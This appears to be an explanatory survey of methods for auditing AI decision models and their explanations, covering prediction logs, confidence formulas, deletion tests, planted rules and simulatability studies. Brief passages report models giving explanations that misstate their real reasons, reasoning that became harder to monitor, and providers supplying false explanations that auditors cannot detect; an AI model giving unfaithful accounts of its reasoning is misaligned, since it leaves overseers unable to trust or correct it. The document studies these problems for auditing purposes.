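*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) gives the developer's own account of the log for EvaluatorDPT, a model from the company Simple Machine Mind. The model reads a short text and gives probabilities to YES (act), NO (block the action) and TBD (leave the decision to a person or another system). If any label's probability reaches its threshold, the system uses the most probable label. Otherwise it uses TBD. For each prediction, the log records an identifier for the input, the model's name and version, the probabilities, the threshold in force, the version of the routing policy and the final label.

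In one test case, the model had to judge whether "maybe something will open up for you" establishes that there may be a job opening at a company. It gave YES a probability of 0.564, although the right label was TBD. The system would answer YES with a threshold of 0.5 for every label, and TBD with a threshold of 0.6. An auditor can therefore use the log to separate the model's part in a bad decision from that of whoever set the threshold.

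An auditor can also rerun the logged cases, although a small mismatch does not prove that anyone changed the log. Julien Delaunay's *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* audited five models that take a text, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option without writing any reasoning. On Delaunay's own computer, identical requests always gave identical outputs. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) put the same questions three times to Jev, a commercial model of this type that outsiders can reach only over the internet. Jev made the same decision for 99.3% of the items, but only about 95% of its probabilities stayed within 0.01.

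The version number matters because an explanation of one version of a model can be false of the next, even when the decision has not changed. Versions 1.13 and 1.14 of Jev agreed on about 99% of decisions. Yet for 10% to 13% of the words or phrases in the inputs, Brom found that the range of possible effects on the prediction in one version did not overlap with the range in the other.

None of the fields in the EvaluatorDPT log records why the model made a prediction, and Chandrasekaran presents the log as an aid to review, without claiming that it guarantees correct decisions. Adding a field for the explanation would not let an auditor tell whether the explanation was true. Suppose a hospital's model bases its prediction only on yesterday's treatment, but the log reads: version 3, probability of antibiotics 0.82, threshold 0.5, decision "treat", explanation "high temperature". An auditor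 reruns the case and gets 0.82 again. She also gets "high temperature" again, because the software that writes the explanations always gives the same output for the same input, so every check succeeds even though the explanation is false.

She could still catch the error if the log contained a second patient who differed from the first only by having a normal temperature. If that patient's probability were also 0.82, the temperature could not explain the prediction. Such pairs will be rare when each patient has several measurements and several days of history, but an auditor who can query the model can create one by changing only the temperature.

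### What the confidence score contains

Many of these models return a number labelled "confidence" along with the probabilities. An auditor might hope that it shows which predictions, or which explanations, deserve her trust. Delaunay worked out what it is. In the four smaller models, which have between 0.8 and 9 billion parameters, it equals

c = 1 − H(p)/ln K, where H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

K is the number of options, and H is the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over them. The formula matched the returned confidence on 600 predictions to within the computer's rounding error. For three options with probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, it gives a confidence of 0.632. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, uses a different formula, (max p − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K), which gives 0.844 for the same probabilities.

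Anyone who has the probabilities can therefore calculate the confidence, so it adds no information. It is also not the chance that the answer is right. Calling it "confidence" would be badly misleading for a model of people. Suppose a network correctly predicts that 60% of people will take the sure $27. The first formula gives a confidence of 0.03, because the probability is spread almost evenly. But that spread reflects disagreement between people, and the prediction may be very reliable.

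Querying a model without the text can be more informative. Brom gave models the question and five answer options but left out the text. Laya, a model whose parameters are public, was right 18% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. After further training on labelled examples, it was right 42% of the time, still without the text. In about two thirds of cases, it picked the option that had been most common in the training examples. An explanation based only on words in the text would leave out a large part of what produced such a decision. The same test on a model of human choices would show how much of a prediction comes from the list of actions alone.

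### Questions asked together

Providers encourage users to put several questions about the same text into one request because it saves time. In Delaunay's audit, adding a multiple-choice question to a request changed the smallest model's answer to a yes-or-no question in 11.7% of 900 cases. On one set of 300 cases, the model's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 82.7%.

Delaunay then varied the order of the questions on 450 of the cases. The answer to the yes-or-no question changed in 22.4% of them when that question came second, but in 0.9% when it came first. It also changed in 0.9% when the other question was "Is the text written in English?", so the longer request cannot be the main cause of the changes. These models process text from beginning to end, so a related question that comes earlier can affect how they answer a later one.

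Size alone does not prevent this. A 4-billion-parameter model from the same family changed at most 0.2% of its answers, while the 27-billion-parameter model changed 16.9% of its yes-or-no answers. An auditor who tests a question by itself may therefore get an explanation that is true of her test but false of the decision she is investigating. She needs the whole request in its original order, so the log should contain it. The same precaution applies to language models of human choice, such as Centaur, which read a participant's earlier responses in the same prompt.

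The log should also include the list of options. When Brom replaced the three options that were neither the model's decision nor its runner-up, the decision or the runner-up changed in roughly 70% to 80% of the items. An explanation of why the model preferred one option to another may therefore no longer apply if the rest of the list changes.

### Removing what the explanation names

If an explanation names the right words, removing them should change the prediction a great deal. Delaunay tested this on 100 texts with the smallest model. For each text, an attribution method ranked the words, and Delaunay removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, rounded up to whole words. The score is the average drop in the probability of the original answer:

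C = average over k of [p(whole text) − p(text without the top k% of words)]

On three-way questions about how one sentence relates to another, removing words at random lowered the probability by 0.20. Removing words chosen by leave-one-out lowered it by 0.59, and removing words chosen by LIME or Shapley attribution lowered it by about 0.66. A list from any of the three methods is clearly more informative than a random one.

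However, the result depends on how the words are removed. When Delaunay replaced each removed word with a placeholder, the drop for random words rose to 0.30 and the best method's drop fell to 0.60. The method's advantage over random words shrank from 0.47 to 0.30, although the model was the same. The test therefore partly measures how the model reacts to strange text. It also favours explanations that were themselves produced by removing words. In a gamble, an auditor cannot delete a payoff and has to choose a replacement, which brings back the problem of the comparison population.

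Brom used a similar test to find out whether a high probability is a sign of a faithful explanation. Two requests in Portuguese show why it might not be. One was for the time difference between California and New York, and Laya classified it with a probability of 0.997. Removing the word "horária" lowered that probability by 0.995. The other was for notifications about calendar events, and Laya classified it with a probability of 0.9999, but removing any one word barely changed it. A list of important words is a good explanation of the first decision and nearly useless for the second, although the two probabilities are almost the same.

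Across 1,000 requests in each language, the correlation between a decision's probability and the result of the deletion test was never stronger than 0.38, and it was positive for some versions of Laya and negative for others. The probabilities did help separate right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.96. An auditor can use them to decide which answers to check, but has to test the explanations separately.

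### Comparing the explanation with good reasons

An auditor may take a shortcut and check only whether the explanation names sensible reasons. Delaunay wrote 300 artificial emergency-room notes in which some sentences described dangerous signs, such as very low blood pressure. A third of the notes also contained an alarming but medically irrelevant sentence, for example about a worried family. About half of the words that the attribution methods ranked highest came from the sentences with dangerous signs, compared with a third for a random ranking. Between 12% and 19% of them came from the irrelevant sentences, compared with about 25% for a random ranking.

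These figures suggest that the model relies on the right things, but they are weak evidence that the explanations are faithful. If the model had relied on the family's worry, a faithful explanation would have included this and received a lower score. For a model of human decisions, that scoring could be backwards. Doctors may well prescribe antibiotics because a parent is worried, and a model that predicts their decisions accurately would then have to use the parent's worry.

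### Rules that the auditor plants

Planting a rule avoids this difficulty, because the auditor decides what the true reason is. Delaunay instructed the models to classify a routine patient note as needing immediate care if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". Without the rule, the probability of immediate care was below 2%, so if it rises to 98% when "velvet" appears, "velvet" is the reason. Some of the 86 cases depended on one word, some on either of two or any of three, and some on two words together. Others added a decoy that the instruction mentioned but that did not trigger the rule.

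Testing explanations requires a model that follows the rule. The smallest model followed it only 34% of the time, compared with 88% to 97% for the others. Delaunay scored explanations on four of the five models, and only where the model had followed the rule, so the results below do not cover all 86 cases.

When either of two words was enough to trigger the rule, leave-one-out found 71% of the words, because removing one leaves the other to trigger it. LIME found 89%, and Shapley attribution found all of them. When any of three words was enough, leave-one-out found 64%, LIME found 57%, and Shapley attribution again found all of them. Every method did almost perfectly when both words were necessary.

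Naming the words is still an incomplete explanation. Shapley attribution splits the credit equally between two words whether either one is enough or both are necessary, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to know what would change the decision. To find it, the auditor can calculate the interaction between the words:

I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

For the earlier network that predicted antibiotics from either fever or a high white-cell count, I is 0.99 − 0.98 − 0.98 + 0.02 = −0.95. If each sign alone had given only 0.02, I would be 0.99 − 0.02 − 0.02 + 0.02 = +0.97. A negative number means that the signs can replace each other, and a positive number means that they work together. In longer texts, the method averages this quantity over the presence and absence of other words. It recovers a rule if it finds the right words and the right sign:

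| Planted rule | Cases | Recovered from probabilities | Recovered from log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two words is enough | 28 | 82% | 100% |
| Any of three words is enough | 28 | 57% | 89% |
| Both words are necessary | 26 | 100% | 92% |

Log-odds help with the first two rules because probabilities bunch together near 1. In an example from the audit, removing one of two warning signs lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a large loss of evidence, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. When both words are necessary, most combinations have probabilities near 0, and log-odds magnify tiny, meaningless differences between them. An auditor who does not know the rule cannot know which scale suits it, but she can calculate both from the same queries and should be wary of a conclusion that appears on only one.

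Someone who plants a rule in the training data still does not fully know how the model works. Brom trained Laya on examples with invented words, two of which determined the answer only when they appeared together. The model learned this rule almost perfectly, but the interaction pattern the rule implies appeared in only 3% to 6% of the test cases. Each word alone shifted the log-odds considerably towards the answer, so an explanation that gave each word some credit of its own would have described the model correctly but contradicted the rule. The expected pattern appeared in every case only for words that could replace each other, so Brom judged the explanation methods on those alone.

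Planting a rule in a model of human decisions takes more work, because a network that reads only payoffs cannot follow an instruction about code words. The auditor has to train a copy on artificial choices, as Zhu and colleagues did with gambles, which requires the maker's training method as well as access to the model. If the explanation method then finds the planted rule, that would show the method can work on such a model, but not that a particular explanation of the original model is true.

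### The cost of two decimal places

When an input is short, an auditor can avoid sampling. Brom divided each text into at most eight words or phrases and queried the model on every combination of them (at most 256), so the resulting effects are exact. For Jev, this cost about $0.0006 per decision.

But Jev returns probabilities rounded to two decimals, and it returned 1.00 for 71% to 79% of the texts. A result of 1.00 means the probability is at least 0.995, so the log-odds are at least 5.29 and have no known upper limit. If the result drops to 0.98 when the auditor removes a word, the new probability is between 0.975 and 0.985, and the new log-odds are between 3.66 and 4.18. The word therefore contributed at least 5.29 − 4.18 = 1.11 to the log-odds, and possibly far more. If the result stays at 1.00, she learns nothing about the size of the word's effect.

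With these limits, Brom could show that at least one word or phrase supported the decision in 60% to 70% of cases, but could identify the most important one in only 17% to 21%. Statistical estimates were too unreliable to settle the remaining cases. Brom tested them on Laya, where the exact effects were known, by rounding its outputs in the same way and calculating ranges that should have contained the exact effects 90% of the time. For the effect of removing one word or phrase, the ranges contained the exact value less than 60% of the time. The provider could remove this obstacle by returning more digits.

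Rounding would matter less for a model of gambles. If the prediction is 60%, a rounding error of half a percentage point changes the log-odds by only about 0.02. Rounding would be a problem again for choices on which nearly everyone agrees.

### Explanations that help a reader predict the model

An auditor can test an explanation in ordinary language for simulatability, which is how well it helps a reader predict the model's other answers. If a model's explanation attributes a diagnosis of heart disease to the patient's age, a reader should be better able to predict the model's answer for a younger patient. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured simulatability for 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.

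Each model answered a question about one case and explained its answer. Another language model then predicted the first model's answer for a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The similar case was a real record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. There were 7,000 such pairs, on subjects such as diabetes, employees who might leave their jobs, and moral dilemmas. The score is

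G = (A_with − A_without)/(1 − A_without)

where A is the share of correct predictions. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, G is 0.10/0.30, or about a third, because they remove a third of the errors.

Every model's explanations helped, with scores ranging from 11% to 37%. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, after subtracting the cases they made worse. Random variation in the models' answers explains only some of the remaining errors. For one version of Gemma, a reader who always knew the most likely answer would have scored 91%, compared with 35% for the explanations.

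Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The substitutes helped almost as much. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes, and the differences were smaller for the other families. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some special knowledge of their own reasoning. But about nine tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model without that knowledge, so the score seems to depend mostly on whether the explanation is a sensible account of the answer, regardless of which model wrote it.

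Some explanations were misleading. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. A reader who believed the stated principle would have expected it to continue again. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. Explanations helped least on the moral dilemmas, where the average score was 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes.

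### How a false explanation can pass

The main objection to simulatability as a test of faithfulness is that a false explanation can also improve predictions. In the hospital example, 90% of the patients who had the drug yesterday were severely ill, and 90% of the others were not. Suppose a model predicts treatment for exactly those patients who had the drug yesterday, but comes with the false explanation "the patient is severely ill". A reader who can see each patient's severity and believes the explanation will predict the model's output correctly for 90% of new patients. If she would have been right half the time without it, G is 0.40/0.50 = 80%, far higher than for any explanation in the study.

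Mayne and colleagues chose real records to avoid absurd cases, such as medically inconsistent patients. But real records also make this error hard to see, because severity and past treatment are correlated in them. An auditor who controls the inputs can expose the error by constructing a case in which a severely ill patient had no drug the day before. The reader's predictions for such patients would always be wrong.

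A true explanation can also fail a test in which readers use it to predict the model's other answers. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and the explanation is that it compared their weights. A reader predicting whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a banknote needs to know what weight the model assigns to a banknote, which the explanation does not mention. A low score may therefore reflect the choice of questions rather than a false explanation.

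The readers in this study were language models, so the results may differ for human auditors. Zhu and colleagues recruited people for their study of gambles, but asked them only which reasoning was more reasonable. A stronger test would be to show people the model's reasoning about one gamble and ask them to predict the model's output for another.

### Training models to be predictable

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) use simulatability to train models as well as to test them. They add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and run the model with and without the cue. A second model reads the reasoning produced with the cue and predicts the answer given without it. The training favours reasoning that makes this prediction correct, so the reasoning should attribute the answer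 to the cue if the cue changed it, and not otherwise.

When the reasoning fails the test, the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence, and Hase and Potts train the model on the rewritten version if it passes. This was five times as efficient as rewarding only the model's own attempts. They aim only to let a reader tell when the model trusts the professor, and they do not penalise it for doing so.

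The score is the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers that the second model detects and the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears. A model that detects 49% of influenced answers and raises no false alarms would score 70 out of 100. Training raised the score by 35 points. On more general pairs of questions, such as asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely, accuracy rose by only 2 points. The improvement did not carry over to cues that argue against an answer instead of for one.

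The method works well for the type of influence that the training covers. But an auditor usually does not know which influence to look for, so the 2-point gain is a better guide to what she can expect. Improvements in one model may also not carry over to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

The training needs no record of anyone's true reasons, so researchers could apply it to a model that predicts choices between gambles. They would reward reasoning that lets a reader predict how the forecast changes when the gamble changes. That reward would penalise the unused reasons that filled the texts in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, at least where those reasons misled the reader.

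### What an explanation is worth to the auditor

An auditor rarely wants to predict a model's output for its own sake. She has to approve the model, block it or send it back. Hullman, Guo and Ustun, in *Explanations Are a Means to an End* (2025), propose judging explanations by how much they could improve such a decision. In simplified form, the value of an explanation e is

V = E[max_a E(S | a, v, e)] − E[max_a E(S | a, v)]

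Here a is the auditor's action, v is what she already knows, and S is how good the outcome is. The formula compares the highest average S she could achieve when she has the explanation to the highest she could achieve when she doesn't.

Suppose that one in five hospital models relies improperly on the ward code. Approving such a model causes a loss of 10 units, blocking a sound one causes a loss of 3, and correct decisions cause no loss. Without explanations, the auditor's average loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 if she approves every model and 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 if she blocks every model, so she approves them. Now suppose that the explanations mention the ward code for 90% of the bad models and 10% of the sound ones, and that she blocks only the models whose explanations mention it. She then wrongly blocks 8% of all models and wrongly approves 2%, for an average loss of 0.08 × 3 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.44. The explanations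 therefore reduce her average loss by 2 − 0.44 = 1.56 units.

If blocking a sound model caused a loss of 30 units instead of 3, the same explanation would be worth nothing, because the auditor would approve every model regardless. So a faithful explanation can be useless for a particular decision, and a somewhat unreliable one can be valuable. The measure gives an upper limit on an explanation's value because it assumes the auditor uses the explanation perfectly.

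To use it that well, the auditor must know the 90% and 10% figures. She could estimate them with planted rules if the explanations she receives in practice come from the same method as those in the test. This may not hold, because an audited party can supply misleading explanations.

### How many cases an auditor needs

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024), study what an auditor can do when she does not trust the provider. Each explanation consists of a simple rule and a region of cases in which the rule is supposed to match the model. For a patient with a fever, the explanation might be "among patients with similar measurements, the model predicts treatment whenever the temperature is above 38.5 °C". The auditor receives the predictions and explanations for a sample of cases, but cannot look inside the model or choose the cases. She can therefore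 check each rule only against the predictions for other sampled cases in its region.

Small regions make it difficult to tell a true explanation from a false one. If a region covers half the range of each of ten unrelated, evenly spread inputs, it contains about one case in a thousand. With thirty inputs, it contains about one in a billion. When no other case in the sample falls in the region, the provider can invent any rule that gives the right answer for the one patient, and the auditor will have no evidence against it.

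Pooling the explanations given to many users helps, since each new case can test several rules at once. But Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows as the region each explanation covers shrinks, and can become impractically large when the model has many inputs. Explanations that apply only very close to one case are therefore the hardest to audit. They are also often the most accurate, because a simple rule can match a complicated model over a short distance.

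It is hard for an auditor to tell a true explanation from a false one largely because she can't choose the inputs. Suppose a rule is wrong for a tenth of the cases it covers. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one error, she needs 22 of those cases, since 0.9²² ≈ 0.10. If the rule covers one case in a thousand, she has to collect about 22,000 predictions to get them. An auditor who can submit cases she wrote herself needs only 22, provided they resemble real ones.
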